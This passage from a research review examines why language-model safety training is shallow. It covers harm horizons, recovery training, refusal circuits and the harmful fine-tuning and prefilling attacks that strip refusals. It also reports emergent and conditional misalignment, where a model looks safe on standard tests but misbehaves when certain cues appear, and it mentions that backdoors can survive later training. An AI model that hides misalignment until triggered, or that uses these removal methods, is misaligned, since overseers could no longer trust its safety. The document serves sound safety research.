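where π is the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives the token, π₀ is the probability that the original aligned model gave it, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the token has become r times as probable as it was, this loss multiplies its usual gradient by 2/(1 + r^βₜ). At the start r is 1 and the factor is 1, so training proceeds normally. Once the token has become ten times as probable, the factor is 0.02 if βₜ is 2, but 0.89 if βₜ is 0.1. A large βₜ therefore stops the model from moving far at that position.

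The constrained loss set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on the attack's 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output 88.9% of the time with the ordinary loss but only 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%.

The constrained runs also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. This warmup helped, since the Llama rate was 29.1% without it, but adding it to the ordinary loss still left the rate at 89.4%. The position of the constraint mattered too. With a weak constraint on every token, the rate of harmful output was 86.2%. A strong constraint on every token held it to 0.5%, but accuracy after fine-tuning on math problems was only 2.1%, compared with 37.4% when only the first five tokens were strongly constrained.

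Including the warmup, the two losses were applied to the same data for the same number of passes, so this experiment is better evidence that the objective matters than the recovery examples are. However, it varies the objective of the later fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose that objective on customers, but anyone with the model's weights can go back to the ordinary loss.

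### Young's theorem

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical argument that standard alignment training must be shallow. It is purely theoretical and reports no experiments. Let y₁, …, y_T be the tokens of a response to some fixed prompt, and let Harm(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for the complete response. Training minimizes

λ E[Harm(y)] + KL(P ‖ P_base)

E is the average over responses the model itself generates, λ is the weight on avoiding harm, and the divergence term keeps the model P close to the base model.

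The derivation follows the expected harm as the response unfolds. Define

hₜ = E[Harm(y) | y₁, …, yₜ]

as the harm to expect once the first t tokens are in place. Before any token, h₀ is the model's average harm. After the last token, h_T is the harm of the finished response. The sequence is a martingale, which means that the average of its next value always equals its current value. If 30% of the continuations from some point are harmful, then averaging over the possible next tokens must still give 30%.

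Each token changes the expected harm by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, which averages to zero. Young calls the average of its square, Iₜ = E[Δₜ²], the harm information at position t. Because the changes at different positions are uncorrelated, the harm information at all positions adds up to the variance of Harm(y). A position has a lot of harm information if the token chosen there strongly affects whether the response turns out harmful.

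To find the gradient, Young uses a standard identity from reinforcement learning: the gradient of an average score is the average of the score times ∇log P(y). Here log P(y) is a sum of one term per token, and the score is h₀ plus the sum of all the changes Δₛ. Multiplying the two sums gives a product for every pair of positions s and t, and most of these average to zero:

- If s comes before t, the earlier change is already fixed when the model chooses token t, and ∇log P for that token averages zero.
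- If s comes after t, the later change averages zero given everything up to t.
- The constant h₀ also drops out, since ∇log P averages zero at every position.

Only the products with s = t remain, which leaves

∇E[Harm(y)] = Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

The covariance compares the possible tokens at position t. If some lead to more harm than others, the gradient raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly. If all lead to the same expected harm, hₜ doesn't vary with the token and the covariance is zero.

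Suppose the first k tokens always determine the harm of the whole response. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. After the harm horizon, hₜ no longer changes, so the harm information is zero and the harm term contributes no gradient.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is either a refusal, which sets the harm to 0, or an agreement to comply, which sets it to 1, each with probability one half. The second token can be anything.

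Before the first token, the expected harm is 0.5. The first token moves it to 0 or 1, a change of 0.5 either way, so the harm information at position one is 0.5² = 0.25. The second token doesn't change the expected harm, so the harm information at position two is 0. The variance of the harm score is also 0.25, and all of it comes from position one.

The gradients follow the same pattern. Let the probability of complying be p = σ(a), where a is an adjustable weight. The average harm is p, and its derivative with respect to a is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the start. The average harm doesn't depend on b, a separate weight that controls the second token, so its derivative with respect to b is zero at every step, however long training lasts.

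Even at position one, more training steps lower the probability of complying, p, only to a limit. Minimizing the full objective, including the divergence from the base model, gives p = 1/(1 + e^λ), which is 0.7% when λ = 5. Once training reaches that value, only a larger λ would lower p further.

Young draws the general conclusion that deep alignment "requires objective modification, not better optimization or more data". Earlier work had left open whether longer training could produce deep alignment, and Young says it could not.

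Later tokens in real responses usually have some effect on harm, so Young also proves a bound for this case. The squared size of the gradient at a position is at most the harm information there, Iₜ, times a constant that reflects how strongly the weights affect the token probabilities. If λ is small and each position has its own weights, the divergence from the base model at a position is at most proportional to λ²Iₜ.

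If this is right, moving the decision later in the response should move the divergence later too. *ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some support, describing models trained to write an assessment before committing to a safety decision. The divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards. But the training also made the reply after the decision safer, which fits a strict horizon less well.

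### Adding a penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes a new term that gives every position something to learn:

μ E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (1 − P(recovery token at t | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

Recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", suggest that the model is turning back toward a refusal. The average is over harmful openings from an outside source, not over the model's own responses. The coefficient μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, can weaken the penalty at later positions.

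Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty adds μγᵗ⁻¹ to the log-odds of recovery, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the base model would recover 1% of the time after some harmful opening. With μ = 5 and γ = 1, the trained model recovers about 60% of the time at any position. With γ = 0.95, recovery falls to about 1.5% by token 50, close to the base model's rate. If the base model's chance of recovery is one in a million, raising it to 50% requires a penalty of about 13.8.

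The penalty has a drawback, because a model that behaves differently at every position must diverge further in total from its base model. Young expects this might reduce fluency or knowledge. The drawback looks modest in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, where recovery training lowered the model's win rate on a general helpfulness test from 51.8% to 49.5% and left most other benchmark scores about the same.

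Young presents the penalty as the theoretical basis for training on recovery examples. If so, "not more data" is too broad, because those examples are more data. They work because they put the model in situations its own responses would rarely create. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. During training, some of the model's reasoning begins with a flawed passage from another model, and the model is trained to recover from it. The passage is unsafe if the request is harmful and overcautious if the request is harmless. The improvement carries over to ordinary inputs, where no flawed passage is inserted.

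### Two other explanations of shallow training

Young's theorem covers training on the model's own responses. It doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, where every token of a written refusal has its own term in the loss, so the gradient need not vanish at later positions. Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call autoregressive consistency, that applies to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a response has begun in a certain way, the base model is already confident about how to continue it.

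Supervised fine-tuning produces only a small gradient on tokens the model already predicts confidently. For a target token with probability p, the gradient that raises its score is 1 − p, so a token at 0.99 gets a gradient of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues show that if the base model gives every token after some position a probability of at least 1 − ε, the gradient from those positions is at most proportional to √ε. In refusal training, most of the gradient then comes from the early tokens that start the refusal.

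Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption by measuring the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probability rose sharply after the first positions and then leveled off. They say that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, where the same thing can be worded in many ways. But the theorem assumes values near 1. At an average probability of 0.5, the average push from training is still half its maximum, and a long refusal has far more late tokens than early ones. Those late tokens may mostly teach the model how to word a refusal rather than whether to refuse, but the theorem doesn't show that.

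The theorem also requires the learning rate to be no larger than a constant divided by the number of steps, which bounds the total distance the weights can travel. Within that bound, later positions stay close to the base model. The theorem doesn't cover training for much longer at the same learning rate, so it can't support Young's claim that longer training never helps.

Another, simpler reason plain refusals don't teach recovery is that they contain no harmful openings, so even a model that learned every token perfectly would have no examples of what to do after one. The control experiment with plain refusals fits this explanation as well as it fits autoregressive consistency.

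In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attribute shallow alignment to next-token training in general. They argue that gradients weaken later in a response because later tokens depend on longer contexts and influence fewer subsequent predictions, so safety training stops before it has finished changing the later positions. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on.

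One difficulty is that pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and models still learn to predict late tokens well. The paper's indicator of incomplete learning is also hard to interpret. It counts base-favored tokens, which the base model considers more probable than the aligned model does. After harmful openings, there were about 45 of these at the earliest positions and 35 at later ones, so by this measure learning was least complete where the training signal was supposed to be strongest. Bach and colleagues attribute the early count to competition between the base and aligned preferences. But each model's probabilities add up to one, so some tokens must be base-favored wherever the two models differ, even if learning is complete.

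They added a penalty on the 100 most base-favored tokens and trained the model toward an exaggerated version of the aligned model. This lowered the success rate of prefilling from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. As with the recovery examples, the baseline models had received no extra training. Of the three explanations, this one leaves the most room for the amount of training to matter, since a weak gradient can still add up over enough steps.

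### When a bad start can still be corrected

Young's claim about longer training holds only if the early tokens determine whether a response is harmful. But a response that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal, and the recovery penalty is worth adding only for that reason. If the first five tokens determined the harm, a refusal at token 40 would not make the response any safer. A better argument for an early horizon is that the reward model scores responses largely on how they begin, and Young mentions that reward models may have horizons of their own.

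Suppose the model in the two-token example can recover. After agreeing to comply, it continues with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, and only continuing is harmful. The harm information at position two is now 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 instead of zero, and the harm gradient for the choice between continuing and stopping is also 0.045. After training has reduced the probability of complying to 1%, this gradient is 0.0009, fifty times smaller.

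The gradient shrinks because the model rarely reaches the situation, much as Qi and colleagues suggested, but it doesn't reach zero. With enough training, the standard objective would divide the odds of continuing by e^λ, however rarely the model complies in the first place. For λ = 5, the probability of continuing would fall from 90% to about 6%. Young's own formula for positions before the horizon has a similar form.

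If a bad start can still be corrected, more training with the standard objective can in principle increase token depth, but it would be very inefficient. A model that complies once in a million responses would almost never produce a bad start to learn from, so supplying harmful openings directly would take far less compute.

The two-token example also shows that the theorem and the measurements it is meant to explain concern different quantities. Young's divergence at each position is an average over the model's own responses, whereas Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers written by another model. If a model learned to recover from every harmful opening, Young's average would barely change, because the model rarely produces such openings. A low value of that average therefore doesn't imply the pattern Qi and colleagues observed.

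### Weights shared across positions

In the two-token example, each token had its own weight. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can also change the model's predictions for the fortieth. Young concludes in an appendix that these later changes are incidental, so the aligned model should differ from the base model at late positions but be no more likely to recover from a harmful opening.

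The proof establishes only that changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with expected harm. This is true because expected harm is constant there, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The result would hold even if training had made the model recover every time, so only an experiment can show whether recovery stays at the base model's level.

The recovery experiments suggest that learning at some token positions spreads to others. The model trained on openings of at most five tokens gave harmful output 8.8% of the time after ten prefilled tokens, compared with 51.5% without the extra training. At 20 tokens the rates were 30.6% and 56.1%, so the benefit faded with distance. Learning from plain refusals seems to spread much less, since Lyu and colleagues measured 75.3% harmful output after 25 tokens.

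### Token depth and later fine-tuning

Young's theorem describes where alignment training changes a model but does not cover later fine-tuning, so it would not refute elasticity even if it held exactly. A defender of the volume view could accept that the objective selects which positions change and still hold that the amount of training determines how hard those changes are to reverse.

The two kinds of depth are plausibly connected. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, because the aligned model assigned those tokens very low probability. The predictions that held most of the safety training's effect therefore changed fastest. Harmless data had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on a summarization task raised harmful output from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, and more than 600 steps raised it only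 to 25.5%. Qi and colleagues suspect that because the summaries lacked the model's usual polite opening, they caused large changes at the first tokens, which also disrupted refusals.

But a model can keep its refusals even if its safety training is shallow. The constrained loss did not extend Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training to later tokens, yet it held harmful output to 4.6% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The model had the same token depth in the run where harmful output reached 88.9%.

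The model with recovery training had much greater token depth, but after the same harmful fine-tuning with the ordinary loss, it still gave harmful output 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model. Its rate under prefilling was only 4.5%. After fine-tuning on the summarization task, it gave harmful output 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the original model. Bach and colleagues found a similar benefit after fine-tuning on general instructions, where 4.4% of responses were harmful with either recovery training or their own method, and 21.4% were harmful with neither.

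In each of these comparisons, the deeper model had also received more safety training, so the volume of training could also explain the improvement. Comparing the models trained with harmful openings of different lengths would be a fairer test, because they differ greatly in token depth but not in the number of safety examples. If the same later fine-tuning removed their refusals at the same rate, token depth would not explain the improved retention.

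## The case that the behavior's requirements determine depth

Elasticity explains the fragility of safety training by the amount of training, and Young's theorem explains it by the objective. Fragility might instead depend on the behavior itself. A pretrained model can already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones and write an apology, so safety training may only need to connect these two abilities. A behavior's requirement is the smallest change to a given model that produces it. If refusal has a small requirement and few other behaviors use the same part of the model, a small amount of later training can undo it, no matter how many steps produced it. Grammar and arithmetic would last longer because many other behaviors rely on them.

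A model with two weights illustrates the idea. Let s stand for grammar and r for a switch that turns refusals on. The model refuses with strength r × s, since even a refusal needs grammar. After safety training, both weights are 1. Someone then fine-tunes the model on well-written harmful answers, which gives the loss

½(rs)² + ½(s − 1)²

The first term penalizes refusing and the second penalizes bad grammar. The loss is zero only when r = 0 and s = 1, so fine-tuning turns the switch off and leaves grammar intact, regardless of how many steps originally set r to 1.

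The model keeps its grammar after this fine-tuning because the harmful answers are grammatical too. It might lose that ability if it were fine-tuned on random strings of letters. So a shared ability may last because later training still relies on it, even if a small change could destroy it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

This view goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 along with a model called LIMA. According to the hypothesis, a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 selected examples could turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

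Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of a model's alignment is superficial in this sense. They changed only the last layer of Llama-2, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They froze everything else and trained this layer to imitate the next-token probabilities of the chat version. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

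| Version | Harmfulness score (lower is safer) | Math accuracy | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.84 | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model trained with the LIMA method | 4.63 | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with a new last layer | 1.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 1.00 | 23.0% | 68% |

The new last layer reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in safety but only about half of its improvement in math. In one example, both models set out a shopping problem in neat steps, but the model with the new layer added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894, while the chat model correctly got $694.

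The LIMA row suggests that some aspects of alignment are easier to train than others. A thousand examples of helpful answers apparently made the model more willing to respond without teaching it what to refuse.

The contrast between safety and math fits the view that a behavior's requirements determine depth, but a change confined to the last layer isn't necessarily small. In Llama-2-7B, that layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens times 4,096 internal values). The safety test also used plain harmful requests, and refusing disguised ones may take more than a new last layer.

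### Measuring a requirement in bits

A more general measure is the length of the shortest program that makes a model perform a task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P_θ is a program that can use the model. Its length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes it contains, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need very long programs need only short ones once a pretrained model is available.

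This measure separates what a behavior requires from the amount of training. Training on 100 examples a thousand times takes a thousand times as many gradient steps as training on them once, but the program that does it is hardly longer, because it only adds a loop.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, that raised the accuracy of Olmo 3's pretrained 32-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems to 72.2%. Without adaptation, none of the three models they tested scored above 29.6%. Reaching a model's best math score required a much larger program, about 5 million bits for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and about 50 billion for SmolLM3, a smaller model.

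In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer weights. They used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on the same math benchmark by training 13 parameters (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

Such figures are only upper limits, as the gap between the two training methods shows. If researchers had tried only supervised fine-tuning, the requirement would have looked at least a hundred times larger. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in every case, so a shorter one may always exist.

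These results also weaken the contrast between refusal and arithmetic. Learning arithmetic from random weights takes a great deal of training, but getting a pretrained model to use it may take an update of only a few hundred bytes. If small requirements make behaviors fragile, the math improvement from such an update should be fragile too, even though the underlying ability is not. None of these studies tested this prediction. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also did not measure the program length of refusal, although they suggest using their method to study how easily people can unlock unsafe abilities in models with public weights.

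### Refusal circuits

Studies of models' internal workings support the idea that post-training often reuses what pretraining built. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews several of them. Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for keeping track of entities in a text. Lee and colleagues, also in 2024, found that DPO bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it.

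Refusal also appears to rely on few components. Wei and colleagues (2024) pruned about 3% of a model's weights, selected for their role in safety, and the model's safety collapsed while its other abilities stayed largely intact. This is some of the most direct evidence that refusal is separable from those abilities, because pruning requires no later fine-tuning.

But the same behavior can have different implementations. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, a form of preference training. They then looked for each model's refusal circuit, the set of components that produce refusals, by replacing activations (the network's internal values) and measuring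 the effect.

In Llama, the component with the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning was a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. This head worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), another of the network's main components, in layer 31. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal so evenly that steering one head had little effect.

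Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective reshapes refusal, but their clearest result across models concerns the content of the training examples. Fine-tuning with reasoning uses the same next-token loss as ordinary fine-tuning, yet the internal directions for refusal it produced were less similar to those from ordinary fine-tuning than ORPO's were. ORPO also used a different dataset, with 11,179 prompts compared with 20,000 for the other methods. The resulting models also differed in how well they refused. On one set of harmful requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 34.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO.

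Refusal may also be more separate from other abilities in some models than in others. When the experimenters pushed the activations of the fine-tuned Llama model toward refusal, its accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero, while Gemma's stayed between 53% and 55%. This could mean that refusal and knowledge overlap more in Llama, although a push of the same nominal strength may have disturbed Llama more.

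Training may not find the smallest change that would produce a refusal, so two models that refuse equally often could differ in how easily they stop refusing. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks and steering but not later fine-tuning, so they can't say which of their circuits would last longest.

### Why small updates can remove a refusal

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers an account of why a small change to the weights can do so much damage. For a small change Δθ to an aligned model, the loss of a skill is approximately

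½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's outputs on that skill respond to a change in each direction. If F is 10,000 times larger in one direction than in another, a step one hundredth as long does the same damage. The paper argues that safety depends on a few directions in which F is very large.

A random update would almost certainly miss them. If there were 1,000 sensitive directions among a billion weights, they would account for about a millionth of its squared length. Fine-tuning isn't random, though. After training for a time t, the change to the weights is approximately

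−t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and ∇g describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g initially misses the sensitive directions, the second term can point into them. The displacement there then grows with t², and because the damage depends on its square, the damage grows with t⁴. This is the origin of the paper's fourth-power law.

To test the theory, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions did dominate. It then measured how far fine-tuning on seven datasets moved two small models along these directions. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the datasets that made the models more harmful generally moved them further along these directions. The movement did not clearly predict harm when fine-tuning used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which restrict the update to far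 fewer trainable numbers.

The evidence does not yet explain why refusals disappear while grammar stays. According to the paper, neural networks typically have a few highly sensitive directions, and the experiment measured F only on safe responses, so it can't show that refusal is unusually sensitive. Comparing those results with F measured on grammatical text or arithmetic would be more informative.

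Huang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by studying output probabilities. In their theory, a change to the model's token scores alters the chance of a safe response by an amount proportional to

π⁺π⁻ (q⁺ − q⁻) · Δz

at each position. As in their rebound formula, π stands for the chance of each kind of response and q for the next-token probabilities within it. Δz is the change in the scores. The theory also weights each position by the probability that the model reaches it. Every response passes through the first position, so a change there has its full effect.

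Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time and its first token determines whether it refuses. Lowering the log-odds of a first token that begins a refusal by 3 would reduce refusals to about 49%. If the model makes this choice similarly for most harmful requests, one small update can affect all of them. Grammar involves many choices in many different contexts, and shifting one token's score would not reverse them. A short harm horizon would therefore also make the behavior's requirements small.

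### The circularity objection

The requirements view is circular if the only evidence that refusal requires little is that fine-tuning removes it easily. To explain that fragility, researchers need to measure what refusal requires in some other way.

Program length and the number of trained parameters meet this condition, since both describe what it takes to produce a behavior. Pruning doesn't require later fine-tuning, but it is itself a test of robustness. The overlap measure in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* is less independent, because researchers must fine-tune the model before calculating it.

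A fair test would measure the requirements of several behaviors in the same base model, then train each behavior to the same level with the same number of gradient steps. If requirements determine depth, identical later fine-tuning should remove the behaviors with small requirements first. The experiment would also need versions with more training, to check whether extra steps make a behavior harder to remove when its requirement stays the same. No one appears to have published this comparison for refusal.

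However, the size of the weight change that produces a behavior should have some connection to the size of the change needed to remove it. If adding a change Δ to a base model's weights produces a refusal, subtracting Δ removes it. A small change can therefore always remove a behavior that a small change produced, though later training may not move the weights in that direction.

Backdoors seem to require little more than a switch that responds to a trigger, yet they can survive later training that rarely involves the trigger. A behavior's requirements may therefore determine only how easily someone could remove it, while the content of later training determines whether it actually disappears.

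A second difficulty is that models trained on more uniform refusals lost their safety faster in Huang and colleagues' experiments, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. Refusal required the same things of the base model in every case, so its requirements can't explain the difference.

### Larsen's hypothesis

In 2026, AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen proposed a related hypothesis that concerns a model's goals and values more than its refusals. He expects a model's alignment to depend mostly on whichever parts of training contributed most to its capabilities.

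The hypothesis distinguishes the fraction of training spent on a goal from the extent to which pursuing that goal produced the model's capabilities. Larsen considers the link to capabilities more important. A model that carries out long projects will probably rely on habits it formed while learning to do so. If it learned to value honesty only in separate exercises, those habits may not involve honesty.

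Larsen compares this to moral education. Making a student write "I won't do X" a hundred times usually has little effect. A single ethics class in high school rarely changes how people live, but a Catholic upbringing at home, at school and in church often does. In this comparison, current alignment training is closest to the ethics class, because most of a model's training is pretraining or reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and math.

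If Larsen is right, a value that a model acquired along with its abilities would be hard to remove without damaging those abilities. In the two-weight example, the value would be part of s. Values could then become embedded without a large increase in the training devoted to them.

Critics raised several objections:

- **Similarity to deployment.** What matters may be how closely training resembles the situations in which people later use the model. A Catholic upbringing takes place in ordinary life, whereas writing lines does not resemble the conduct it is meant to change.
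- **Separable motives.** Developers might teach skills and motives separately, with alignment training before and after capability training, so that the model uses its learned habits only in the service of acceptable goals.
- **Missing stakes.** Even perfect rewards on coding tasks would say little about whether a model should respect human control, because human control is not at stake in those tasks.
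- **The source of capabilities.** Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right already. Pretraining may therefore be the main source of capabilities, and developers would have to build alignment into that stage.

Morris and colleagues' result gives the last objection some support. If reinforcement learning needs only 13 parameters to reach 91% on grade-school math, it probably drew on abilities the model already had. Long projects may be different, since they require a model to plan and recover from its own mistakes over many steps.

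Larsen's distinction is hard to test with existing models because developers usually train values and capabilities on different data. An experimenter could train two models on the same number of examples of a value, with one model learning a new skill from those examples and the other learning it from other data. If Larsen is right, removing the value would damage the skill more in the first model.

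### Emergent misalignment

Critics also pointed out that narrow training sometimes changes a model's wider character. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets.

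On the requirements view, a small dataset can change so much because pretraining has already taught the model to imitate manipulative or malicious writers. Fine-tuning may only need to make that kind of writing more likely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found signs of this in models' internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often interpret. Fine-tuning shifted only 7–27% of the features, and a small fraction accounted for most of the total shift. Across models, training on harmful data amplified features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

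The broad change may even be easier to learn than the narrow one. To give bad advice only about money, a model must learn both to give bad advice and to restrict it to one subject, while a model that gives bad advice everywhere doesn't need to learn the restriction. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the broad solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, as one would expect if it required the model to learn less.

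In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether they could avoid the broad solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced a model that fit the data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to find, but the search covered one model, one dataset and two families of schedules.

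*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that one general switch produces emergent misalignment. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of test prompts and training data before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, even though the content was the same.

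In an Olmo model, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical advice and on financial advice, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Fine-tuning may therefore make small changes that reuse existing features, but different data seem to produce different changes.

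Emergent misalignment also shows that a behavior can affect many answers even when few abilities depend on it. A model can stop giving malicious advice and still write well. If the requirements view is right, emergent misalignment should therefore be easy to reverse despite its breadth. Huang and colleagues observed a quick reversal, which fits this prediction.

The speed of this reversal may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed enough to realign the model, which then stayed aligned even when trained on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

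Later training can also restrict a behavior to certain contexts without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on helpful, honest and harmless examples could make it look safe on standard tests. But when a prompt contained certain cues, the model was as broadly misaligned as one that had received no corrective training.

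## Does heavily trained knowledge resist being overwritten?

The volume view's main support outside safety research is the everyday observation that language models can still write grammatical English and name the capital of France after repeated fine-tuning. They learned both from text that repeats them many times. If repetition protects this knowledge, more repetition might protect a refusal too. Researchers in continual learning, the study of how networks learn one thing after another, have measured how later training affects earlier knowledge. Some of their experiments controlled everything the model had seen.

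### Catastrophic forgetting and the local formula

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, in networks far smaller than today's. It happens because the same weights are used for many tasks, and the loss function for the new task doesn't penalize worse performance on the old ones.

When training changes the weights by a small amount δ, the loss on an old task changes by about

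g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the old task's loss, and H is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. The first term depends on whether the update goes with or against g, and the second depends on the loss's curvature in the direction of the update. The second term has the same form as the damage formula in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, with H in place of the Fisher information matrix.

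The formula does not include the number of tokens or steps used to teach the old task. Past training can therefore matter only through g, H or δ, and δ depends on the later data and on the weights at which later training starts.

Longer training could make a fact harder to overwrite. It brings the fact's gradient closer to zero, which shrinks the first term, and it may also lower the curvature. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to that answer's log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. An update that lowers the log-odds by 3 would reduce a probability of 0.9 to 0.31, but 0.999 only to 0.98. This is probably the best argument for the volume view, because it doesn't require any pull back toward the pretraining data.

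But each further increase in this protection takes more training than the last. If each gradient step raises the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, a fact that starts at 50% needs about 100 times as many steps to reach 99.9% as to reach 90%. The example also assumes that the later update shifts both facts equally. If extra training made the network more sensitive to changes in its weights, the better-learned fact could shift more and lose its advantage.

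### Pretrained models that forget little

Some of the best evidence for resistance comes from vision-language-action models, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained two of them, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, on sequences of ten tasks such as picking up and placing objects. Training on each new task also included 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about 20% of the original data. GR00T's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and Pi0's rose by 1.6 points. The success rates of three small models without pretraining fell by between 12.7 and 24.5 points.

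This resistance depended on the stored samples. Without them, Pi0 lost 70 points on one set of tasks and GR00T lost 75. The researchers also tried penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, which amounts to penalizing an estimate of δᵀHδ. With this penalty, Pi0 still lost 61 points, and the penalty did not help GR00T.

The models learned these robot skills after pretraining, so the experiment tests whether pretraining helps a model keep skills it learns later, not whether the pretrained knowledge itself lasts. A comparison of three versions of Pi0 suggests that pretraining does help when old data is scarce. One version was pretrained on images, text and robot data, one only on images and text, and one not at all. With 1,000 stored samples per task, all three forgot little, although the version without pretraining was worse at the tasks. With only ten samples per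 task, all three forgot a lot, but the fully pretrained version forgot the least.

Mixing old data into later training, known as replay, also works well for language models. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text. They found that the rise in pretraining loss was close to

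A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. For code from GitHub, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61, so 1% replay has the same effect as making the model sixteen times larger, and it cuts the main term by more than 80%.

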